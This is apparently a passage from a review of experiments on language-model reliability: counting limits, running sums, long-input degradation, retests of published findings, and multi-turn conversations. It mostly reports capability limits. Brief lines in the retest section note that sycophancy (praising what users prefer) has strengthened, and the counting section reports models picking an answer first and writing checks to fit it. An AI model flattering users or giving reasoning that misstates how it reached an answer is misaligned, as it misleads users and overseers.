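Stronger models have since done much better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave card sorting to ten models, with up to 4,000 tokens of thinking per turn. In the text version, the best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored within the range of the 11 people tested. Transformers can therefore do multi-turn card sorting, and the earlier failures were mainly by small open models. On picture cards, the weaker models in this study made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by going back to one that the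 feedback had ruled out.

### What a human test measures in a model

Adapting a test for a model often removes what makes the test hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues used a search game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to reopen empty ones. People find it hard to remember which boxes they have opened, but they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a written record of their moves. The models always had that record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Adding a text description with no new information to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. A low score from a person would suggest poor memory, but GPT-5's difficulty was in working from the picture.

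Psychologists also trust these tests because people's scores on some of them tend to rise and fall together, which helps justify grouping them under a name such as working memory or cognitive control. Hou and colleagues checked whether such groupings hold for models. They sorted 13 tests into the usual categories and tested whether a model's scores on some tests in a category helped predict its score on another. The categories did not predict scores reliably better than random groupings of the same sizes. A poor Stroop score is therefore weak evidence that a model will do badly on other tests of control, and even weaker evidence of how it will handle a contract or a laboratory protocol.

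The comparison between conditions remains valid for any system. GPT-4o named the colours of forty strings of X but failed when the strings were replaced with conflicting words, which is good evidence that the words caused the failure, whatever the missing ability is called. The same design would work on practical tasks. An experimenter could ask a model to copy measurements exactly from a long table, and compare its performance on tables of ordinary values and tables of values that look like misprints. Patel told Dolan that few tasks involve a competing response as strong as reading is in the Stroop task, so the effect in ordinary work may be much smaller.

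## Experiments with simple steps repeated many times

A list of mismatched colour words combines many steps with a conflict at each one. To study the steps alone, experimenters pick an operation that a model almost never gets wrong when it does it once, then ask the model to repeat it ten, a hundred or a thousand times. The prompt states the rule and supplies any facts the rule needs, so missing knowledge or a bad plan can't explain a failure. A short program generates new problems along with their answers, so the model can't have memorised them. The experimenters also switch off tools, because a model that could run code would seldom fail.

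These experiments separate a model's ability to carry out a plan from its ability to make one, but they need further controls to distinguish the effect of more steps from the effect of more text.

### Letter shifting, addition and Pauli strings

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on up to three tasks each. In the letter-shifting task, the model replaces every letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, and the last letter of the alphabet with the first. In the addition task, it adds two numbers of equal length. In the third task, which comes from quantum physics, it multiplies two Pauli strings, which are rows of the symbols I, X, Y and Z. The model multiplies the strings symbol by symbol, using a small table. Some of these products include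 a factor such as −1 or i, and the model must also multiply all these factors together. An answer counted as correct only if every part of it was right.

If each step had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would follow the pⁿ formula and decline exponentially with length. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy instead stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply. Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths ranging from 7 letters (Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet) to 344 digits (Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition). These lengths are tiny compared with the models' context windows, so the models had not reached their context limits.

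The researchers describe the drop with a formula in which the error rate per step grows with the number of steps, N:

P(all N steps right) = exp(−b · N · a^(N−1))

Here b is the error rate on a very short task, and a is the factor by which each extra step multiplies that rate. When a is 1, the errors are independent. The fitted values of a ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. The table shows the effect of a = 1.05 when b is 0.001, or one error per thousand steps.

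| Steps | Success with a = 1.05 | Success with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 99% |
| 25 | 92% | 98% |
| 50 | 58% | 95% |
| 75 | 6% | 93% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 90% |

This model succeeds on 92% of 25-step tasks. Extrapolating from that rate, assuming independent errors, gives about 72% success at 100 steps, but the model almost always fails at that length.

Other formulas describe the data about as well. Of the four curves that allow a steeper drop, another fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations and this one on only three. All four typically agreed to within 6% on where accuracy drops. The evidence for a cliff is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

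Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the cliff, since they make accuracy fall more slowly than the exponential curve, and here it fell faster. But because only whole answers were scored, the results don't show whether only the later letters went wrong more often or the early ones did too. Zhao's chains of calculations, in which extra steps made the first 24 harder, suggest that both are possible.

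A test by Hou, Zhou and colleagues on Pauli strings gives better evidence that length itself raises the error rate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on parts of a string in separate prompts, the string length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. If errors were independent, splitting the string would have made no difference, because the model would still take the same number of steps with the same risk at each. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it joined the parts. Even when every part was right, it joined them incorrectly 18% of the time with two parts and 24% with three.

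The cause of the cliff remains unknown. The researchers offer a model adapted from the physics of magnets, in which correctness at each position can affect correctness at every other. The model produces a cliff only because they assume that these influences stay equally strong as the string gets longer. With the scaling that physicists normally use, the cliff disappears.

The exact lengths also depend on how the problems were presented. Each prompt contained ten problems, so at 167 letters, the length at which GPT-5 got half the strings right, it had to produce 1,670 letters in one reply. Models might manage longer strings if they received them one at a time. The ten answers in a reply also tended to be right or wrong together. For Pauli strings, the researchers estimated that 100 problems therefore provided about as much information as 20 independent ones.

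### Running sums and self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used a task in which a model keeps a running sum. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to the total. The model doesn't have to decide what to do next or recall any facts from outside the prompt.

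In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and answered without thinking. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although a single step was already easy for much smaller ones.

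Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The growing text might have caused this, or the model's own mistakes might have made further mistakes more likely. Comparing runs with and without early errors would not show which explanation is right, because the runs with early errors may contain harder sums.

The researchers instead replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history was completely correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the conversation. Any further drop at turn 100 when the history contained errors had to come from those errors.

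Most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a correct history, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. Greater size therefore solved the problem of length, at least over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

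Self-conditioning may be a side effect of models' useful ability to learn a task partly from examples in the prompt. A history of wrong sums looks like examples of how to get the sums wrong. The mixed Stroop lists may have misled models in a similar way. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one set in a simulated web shop.

The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when thinking was on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because training that rewarded correct results weakened their tendency to continue patterns in the text. Another possible explanation is that the models worked out each turn separately, since their thinking did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not think, which fits the second explanation.

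The last experiment put all the words into a single turn and measured the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, no model got beyond six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words. If errors were independent and any one error spoiled the sum, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps.

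The table compares this result with the same models' results on addition and on letter shifting with a 13-letter alphabet. The thresholds differ, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Model | Words in a running sum (80% success) | Letters shifted (50% success) | Digits in an addition (50% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 167 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 16 | 244 |
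| Grok 4 | 384 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 21 | 344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro manages the shortest running sums in the table but the longest additions. Claude Sonnet 4 handles over three times as many digits as Grok 4 but less than a third as many letters. The number of steps a model can execute reliably therefore depends on the task, even when every step is trivial. Part of the difference may come from training, which presumably includes far more addition than letter shifting.

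All four models date from 2025. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* includes a similar running-total test of three newer models, with a limit of 320 updates. Gemini 3.7 Flash became unreliable at 276. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were still reliable at 320, so the test can't show whether either would match GPT-5's 2,176.

### Counting identical items

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan reduced the repeated step to adding one. They gave models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared. All 126 model variants lost count on sequences far shorter than their context windows. *A minimal probe*, a later version of the same study, used a stricter scoring method and tested 205 models.

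In that version, a model's limit is the length up to which it gives the exact count most of the time. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. Accuracy typically dropped from above 80% to below 20% as the length increased by only about a tenth of the limit. Claude Fable 5, for instance, was nearly always right up to about 313 items and nearly always wrong from 345.

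Past the limit, many wrong answers are round numbers. In the May study, the most common wrong answer was 500, which was often far from the true count. Dai and Fan concluded that models have a limited number of internal counting states, like a person counting on their fingers, and guess once these run out.

Dai and Fan's later results show that some models keep part of the count. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so the last two digits were still correct. Asked for only the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths of up to 479 items. It also undercounted by 100 when it wrote its answers in words, so the error did not come from writing out the digits.

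How far a model can count also depends on the symbols in the text more than it should. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by the section sign (§). A person who knows how to count would hardly notice the change. The model seems to have learned something tied to particular kinds of text instead of a general procedure.

Dai and Fan stress how little counting has improved. The median counting limit rose from 35 items for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. But the 2023 group had only four models. The median for the 22 models of 2024 was 27, and the limit has doubled since then. Some models also count much worse than the ones they replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but Opus 4.8 only to between 109 and 133, although later Opus models scored higher on abstract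 puzzles. Counting capacity is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is better overall.

Counting capacity may still be related to performance on long tasks. Among 24 models, those that could count further also tended to have longer time horizons on METR's tasks, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. They compared counting with 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance finding more likely, but this relationship remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. It is uncertain whether counting capacity improves predictions of a model's time horizon, because the estimated gain was small and its margin of error included zero.

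### Does a second task use the same capacity?

If counting depends on a limited internal resource, other demanding work should reduce how far a model can count. In the May study, Dai and Fan asked GPT-5.4 mini to count while answering questions about reasoning, code, mathematics or general knowledge. The reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did. Keeping a second count interfered less. Dai and Fan took this as evidence that counting and complex problems compete for the same resource.

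The later experiments weaken that claim. In single tests, applying a rule to a row of digits cut the counting limit by 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and by 28% in Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers repeated each test five times, neither model did worse than with undemanding text of the same length, so the first results were probably chance variation between runs. Only the interference from following a chain of references, which cut Claude Sonnet 5's limit by a third, appeared in all five tests. Two tasks can evidently interfere with each other, but there is little sign of a general resource that every kind of work uses up.

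### The count inside the network

When an open model miscounts, researchers can look inside it to see whether it lacks the count or has the count but fails to use it. Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items and soon began to answer 60 regardless of the true number. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, and found a pattern that increased with the count. This pattern broke down at the same length as the answers did.

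They then copied activations from a run with one count into a run with another. Copying the activations at the repeated letters changed the answer most in the middle layers, around layer 31 of 62. Copying the activations at the final token changed the answer only near layer 51. The network seems to build up the count across the letters in its middle layers and pass it to the final position in later layers. But forcing the counting pattern to the correct value did not reliably repair a failed count, so the pattern can't be all that the network uses.

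Other models retain more of the count. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra could still estimate it from the activations of two models of about 30 billion parameters when the models answered wrongly. The internal states for neighbouring large numbers were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small numbers. In six open models, Dai and Fan found that a signal in the early layers still rose with the count past the limit, though usually less steeply, while the signal in the last layer fell. They could not read off the exact number anywhere. These networks therefore still encode a rough quantity after they lose the exact count, but their answers do not reliably reflect it.

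### Why thinking helps with sums but not with counting

Thinking increased the number of additions the DeepSeek models could do from fewer than four to more than 100, but it made almost no difference to counting. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with thinking on and off. The median change in the counting limit was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with thinking on. Seven models gained more than half their original limit, and two lost more than a third. Sixteen of the models had used up their token allowance while thinking, but quadrupling it raised the median gain to only one item.

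Written notes help a model keep its place more in the running sum than in the counting task. Each word in the running sum is distinct, so a model can write "table, 12, total 57", find "table" in the list and continue with the next word. In the counting task, a model can write "40", but nothing in the sequence shows which letter was the fortieth, so it would have to count from the beginning to find its place again.

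Tests of both abilities in the same models support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 identical letters but was still reliable after 320 updates to a running total. In another task, models followed four objects through a series of swaps, each described in the prompt. Thinking let 12 of 13 models follow longer series, typically 4.6 times as long, but it raised the counting limit by only about 7%.

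This can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy a sequence of up to 448 letters exactly, so it should be able to count well past 89 by numbering each letter as it copies and giving the last number as its answer. Numbering may make it harder for a model to keep its place, but the models also used their thinking badly.

Dai and Fan read the thinking behind 697 wrong answers, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from the written work. Some models chose a number first and then wrote checks that agreed with it. Others numbered the items but stopped at a round total or continued past the end. One model stopped counting at 93 and answered 198 without further work, which was correct. The thinking text that companies release can be a summary, so it may leave out some of the work. Still, if poor technique is part of the problem, training could improve counting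 even when the items are identical.

Most professional work is closer to the running sum. Table rows have labels and lines of code usually differ, so a model can note its place. Counting repeats in a stretch of DNA, or empty cells in a column, is closer to the letter task. Numbering the items beforehand would remove the difficulty, because the model could read off the last number.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

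These experiments bear on an argument that began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave thinking models puzzles that could be made larger, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to think less, although they had tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had basic limits in reasoning.

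A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed part of the collapse to the test. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move, and at ten tokens per move, fifteen disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, more than these models could write in one reply. Lawsen reported that models could instead write a short program that produced the full solution. The models also got no credit on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the puzzle's rules with a boat for three.

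Both objections are sound, but they don't explain all the failures. Listing the moves for ten disks takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could complete the 31 moves for five disks but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, so the number of moves can't have caused that failure.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models failed at execution, not planning, because they followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. A further Apple result on the Tower of Hanoi fits this explanation. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, although they should have improved if they had lacked only the plan. The explanation fits the river-crossing puzzle less well, because it took few moves to solve.

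Plotting the results against the number of disks also made the collapse look more sudden. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve 53% of puzzles with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten. On the chart, this looks like an ability that vanishes between seven and ten disks, even though the error rate per move stays the same.

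## Experiments with long inputs

Experimenters separate the effect of extra text from that of extra steps by keeping the question and the evidence the same and adding material the model doesn't need. According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), researchers have usually blamed any loss of accuracy on retrieval, meaning that the model can't find the evidence among the extra text. But a model might also find the evidence and use it badly, in which case better retrieval would not help.

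### How extra text dilutes attention

Extra text dilutes the attention on a relevant token unless the token's score is high enough to make up for it. To see how high, suppose the token scores s points higher than each of n other tokens, and those others all score the same. Its share of the attention is then

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

where e is about 2.718. The token holds half the weight when eˢ equals n, which means s = ln n. That takes an advantage of 6.9 points among 1,000 other tokens and 11.5 points among 100,000.

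A hundred times as much text therefore raises the advantage needed by only 4.6 points, but training mostly on short texts does little to teach a network this larger advantage. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) lists both the spreading of attention and the shortage of long training texts among the likely causes of failure on long inputs.

Text that resembles the evidence can do more harm than a much larger amount of unrelated text. If the relevant token scores 14 and 100,000 others score 0, the relevant token gets 92% of the attention weight. Adding ten tokens that score 13, perhaps from similar clauses in the same contract, would cut its share to 21%.

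A small share of attention doesn't always cause failure, because a transformer runs many attention calculations in parallel and any of them may single out the right token. But some tasks require a model to consider the whole input. In *Attention Overflow* (2024), Damien Sileo gave models a list and asked for something missing from it, such as another film for someone who had liked the films listed. With around 100 items, the leading models of mid-2024 began to suggest ones already on the list. Sileo attributes these repeats to the need to attend to all the items at once.

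### Facts in the middle

The best-known experiment on long inputs is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it was at the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. When given 20 documents with the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than when given no documents.

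Dilution alone doesn't explain this pattern, because the number of competing tokens is the same wherever the document sits. The models must also have treated positions differently. A 2026 retest, described below, found that newer models have largely lost this weakness, at least in the original kind of test.

Many later tests require the model to find a fact hidden in a long text. Du and colleagues argue that high scores on these tests can overstate progress, because finding a fact is only part of most tasks.

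### When the model can find the evidence

To separate finding evidence from using it, Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, and the question at the end. They filled the space between with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays. Three tasks used problems from standard sets of school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. In a fourth, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add up three of them.

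In a separate test, two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), had to recite the evidence and the question. Any difference from the original counted as a failure.

Accuracy often fell even when the models could still recite the problems. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems, the same as without filler, but its accuracy on them dropped from 63% to 39%. Mistral's accuracy at adding three variables fell from 68% to 2%, while its recitation score only fell from 100% to 99%.

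The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85%. These figures are percentage points and match the results with the essay filler. The range leaves out Llama's smaller loss of 12 points on the mathematics problems. Mistral's score for reciting the multiple-choice problems fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, so poor retrieval may explain some of its errors there.

Essays might distract a model as well as lengthen the input, so the researchers repeated the experiment with blank spaces instead. One problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model found the evidence it needed and used it to work out that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

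The researchers also masked the filler, excluding it from the attention calculation. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | Llama: essays | Llama: spaces | Llama: masked | Mistral: essays | Mistral: spaces | Mistral: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 85 | 48 | 50 | 66 | 28 | 34 |
| School mathematics | 12 | 7 | 20 | 34 | 30 | 15 |
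| Multiple choice | 24 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Programming | 48 | 32 | 50 | 35 | 11 | 8 |

Essays hurt performance more than spaces did in every row, which suggests that the content of the filler matters. Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers ran each experiment only once. For example, Mistral's score on the mathematics problems without any filler was 70.6% in one experiment and 64.5% in another.

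### What masking rules out

Dilution can't explain the losses that occur when the filler is masked. Masked tokens get no attention weight, so the model attends to the same evidence and question as in the short version of the problem, and n in the formula is the same.

Masked tokens still take up 30,000 positions, so the model processes the question as if it were 30,000 tokens away from the evidence. Both models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier research that found models see some positions much more often than others during training. A model trained on few examples with long distances could score the evidence badly even when no other text competes with it.

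In another version, the researchers put the spaces before the evidence and placed the question right after it. This kept the evidence as close to the question as in the short problem, but at 30,000 tokens Llama still lost 7 to 20 points and Mistral 8 to 17. Distance can't explain these losses, but dilution could, because the spaces were not masked.

Du and colleagues conclude that length by itself harms performance, but none of their experiments removed dilution and distance at the same time. Placing masked filler before the evidence would remove both. If the models then did as well as they did on the short problems, these two known mechanisms would be enough to explain the results.

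Masking may also cause problems of its own. Llama's performance on the mathematics problems dropped more with masked filler than with essays, although masking should remove any distraction. Masking leaves a long empty gap in the token positions, unlike ordinary training text, so part of the drop may be an artifact of the test.

Larger models were much steadier. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and at most 3 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics and lost at most 4 on the others. Both models added the three variables perfectly at every length. Gemini's loss of 1.8 points on programming is three of the 164 exercises, which could easily be chance.

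The researchers could not mask tokens inside these two models, and they did not test recitation because such models sometimes refused to recite. The strong claim, that accuracy falls substantially even when retrieval is nearly perfect, therefore rests on the two small models. One of them, Mistral, regained most of its lost accuracy on the mathematics problems when it first recited the evidence and then answered from the recitation alone.

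### A threshold in one Qwen model

Wang and colleagues used texts at their natural lengths instead of adding artificial filler, such as the 30,000 spaces that few people would ever put after a problem. They put 1,000 reading-comprehension questions to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a context window of about 131,000 tokens. They scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous content.

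The average score was 0.57 on texts that filled up to 40% of the context window, or about 52,000 tokens. It fell to 0.30 at 50% of the window and stayed near 0.28 up to 95%. This sharp drop looks like the ones in the letter-shifting and counting experiments.

Using texts at their natural lengths makes the effect of length hard to isolate, because each length comes with different texts and questions. The short texts came from SQuAD and the long ones from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories. The change of dataset can't directly explain the sharp drop in performance, since all the texts that filled more than 20% of the window came from NarrativeQA. But longer stories may have harder questions. Asking the same question about shorter and longer versions of a story would show whether length or question difficulty caused the drop, but it would require cutting or padding the text.

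Wang and colleagues also calculate where the cliff should be. They estimate that the rotary encoding repeats after about 63,000 tokens, roughly half the window, making more distant positions indistinguishable. This agrees less well with the measured cliff than it seems to, because their formula multiplies the repeat length by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the cliff at 19–24% of the window. Rotary encoding also combines many speeds of rotation, so two positions that coincide at one speed still differ at others.

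The result comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters, and there is little reason to expect other models' performance to drop sharply at 40–50% of the window. Du and colleagues' experiment with Llama contradicts that pattern. Llama's window holds 128,000 tokens, but its accuracy at adding variables fell from 96% to 37% with 7,500 tokens of essays in the input, about 6% of the window. A safe length has to be found by testing the particular model on the particular kind of task.

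### Retesting 50 published findings

All the models in these experiments were out of date by late 2026. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) examines how quickly such results become outdated. It retests 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. These include large and small models, with both open and closed weights.

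For each claim, Queen and Zou measured the effect in every model and fitted a trend line by release date. They then expressed the line's value on 30 September 2026 as a fraction of the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as when it was published and 0 means it has gone. A claim has "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remains, and "weakened" if the effect has shrunk substantially but more than a fifth remains.

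| Verdict | Claims | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Missing facts in the middle of long inputs, miscounting letters, inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Trouble with instructions spread over several turns, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Favouring their own answers when acting as judges, praising what the user prefers, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

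Most of the expired claims concern things models could not do. Five of the nine claims about reasoning have expired, as have six of the eleven about deception and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Some basic weaknesses have shrunk but not disappeared. Models still have some difficulty combining two facts to answer a question, and inferring that B is A after learning that A is B, a failure known as the "reversal curse".

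Some recent models invent far fewer citations than earlier ones did. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works cited by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a reference, though some other recent models still did.

Most of the 50 effects had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, adds that the claims date from late 2022 to late 2025 and that those that expired lasted about 16 months on average. The claim that models reason for too long about simple arithmetic lasted only six weeks.

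Academic publishing struggles to keep up with new models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined more than 1,800 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old, up from 16% in 2023. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner's (2026) commentary on the retest, cites an April 2026 paper that tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, and reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on certain questions.

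### What an expired claim leaves open

Queen and Zou note that a claim can expire while the effect remains strong in some current models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all 20. Anyone who uses a small open model to save money or keep data private can't assume that it has improved in line with the trend.

A large effect can also still matter after shrinking to a fifth of its original size. For example, a fall in the share of invented citations from 55% to 11% would be enough to count as expired, but an 11% rate would still make a model's bibliography unusable without checking. The best current models invent far fewer citations than that, though the "expired" label doesn't guarantee a rate that low.

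The retest's main limitation for long inputs is that it repeats the original set-ups, including their lengths. The 20 documents in *Lost in the Middle* came to roughly 4,000 tokens, while current models can accept hundreds of thousands. Good performance at the old length doesn't show that a model will find a fact in the middle of a document a hundred times longer. Similarly, models now rarely miscount the letters in an ordinary word, but Dai and Fan found that even models released in 2026 lose count of longer runs of identical items.

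A retest of known failures also can't reveal new ones, such as the decline in counting from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

The losses that Du and colleagues measured may have shrunk, as other effects have, especially since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 already lost little in 2024. Extra undemanding text also made no difference to Claude Sonnet 5 in Dai and Fan's counting tests. Anyone with access to a current model can repeat the versions with essays and spaces, but masking requires control of the attention calculation, so only developers can repeat that version on closed models.

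## Simulated conversations and delegated editing

In most of the experiments so far, the model receives the whole task at the start. In ordinary use, people often ask for something, read the reply and then add a detail they left out. They may also ask a model to make one change after another to the same document. Researchers have simulated both, using software in place of the person.

### Instructions in pieces

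*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models perform when they receive an instruction all at once and when they receive it piece by piece. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation*.

One of the instructions was a school mathematics problem about how long Jay needs to prepare 60 snowballs for a snowball fight, making 20 an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, which leaves a gain of 12, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four add that the fight is with Jay's sister, that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that the target is 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. If the messages arrive in that order, the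 first four imply an answer of three hours, and a model that has given that answer must change it after the fifth.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and rewording it slightly. If the tested model asked a question, GPT-4o-mini could reply with the relevant piece. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. Only the tested model's best attempt counted, so it had several chances to answer correctly, whereas it had one when it received the whole instruction at once.

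The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with about 100 instructions for each and ten runs per instruction. With the comparison conditions, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. All the models were available by May 2025, when the study first appeared as a preprint.

Cutting up an instruction might lose information or make it harder to understand. To check, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Models scored about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the cutting did little harm. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original instruction, so a model that had scored 90 would typically score about 55. The table gives the scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested.

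| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 | 96 | 68 |
| Database queries | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Commands to other software | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| Captions for tables | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| School mathematics | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Summaries with citations | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Input length can't explain much of the drop. Most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, and the longest took fewer than 20,000. The number of turns isn't enough to cause it either. In a further test, the simulated user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a document to translate two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than when given the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation unchanged, whereas a new fact about snowballs changes the entire answer.

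### Best and worst runs

A lower average can mean that a model has lost the ability to do some tasks, or that it can still do them but succeeds less often. Laban and colleagues used two measures to distinguish these cases. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the best score. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the gap between the best and worst scores.

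In one example with ten instructions, average success falls from 90% to 60%. If the model always succeeds on six instructions and always fails on four, its aptitude drops to 60 and its unreliability is zero. If it succeeds in six or seven runs out of ten on nine of the instructions, its aptitude stays at 90 but its unreliability is 90.

The results were closer to the second case. Across the 15 models, splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-best score fell from 83 to 71, and its near-worst score fell from 70 to 20. Stronger models were also more reliable when the instructions came in a single message, but when the instructions were split, the gap between near-best and near-worst scores was around 50 points for strong and weak models alike.

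These measures are crude on pass-or-fail tasks. Two successes in ten runs are enough to give an instruction the maximum aptitude score, and two failures are enough to bring its 10th percentile down to zero. An instruction that succeeds eight times out of ten therefore gets the same unreliability score as one that succeeds five times. A gap of 50 points means that about half the instructions had mixed results, but it doesn't show how often runs on those instructions failed.

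Making the models less random helped little. With GPT-4o's temperature at zero, its gap was about 3 points when it received the whole instruction. When it received the instruction in pieces, the gap was about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. If two runs of the same task differ slightly in an early reply, the user can reveal a different piece next, and the conversations then diverge.

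Splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to reduce reliability. The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's gap rose from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The researchers concluded that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one, but finer splitting did seem to make GPT-4o less reliable.

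### Four behaviours that may explain the drop

Laban and colleagues looked through the recorded conversations for causes and found four likely ones.

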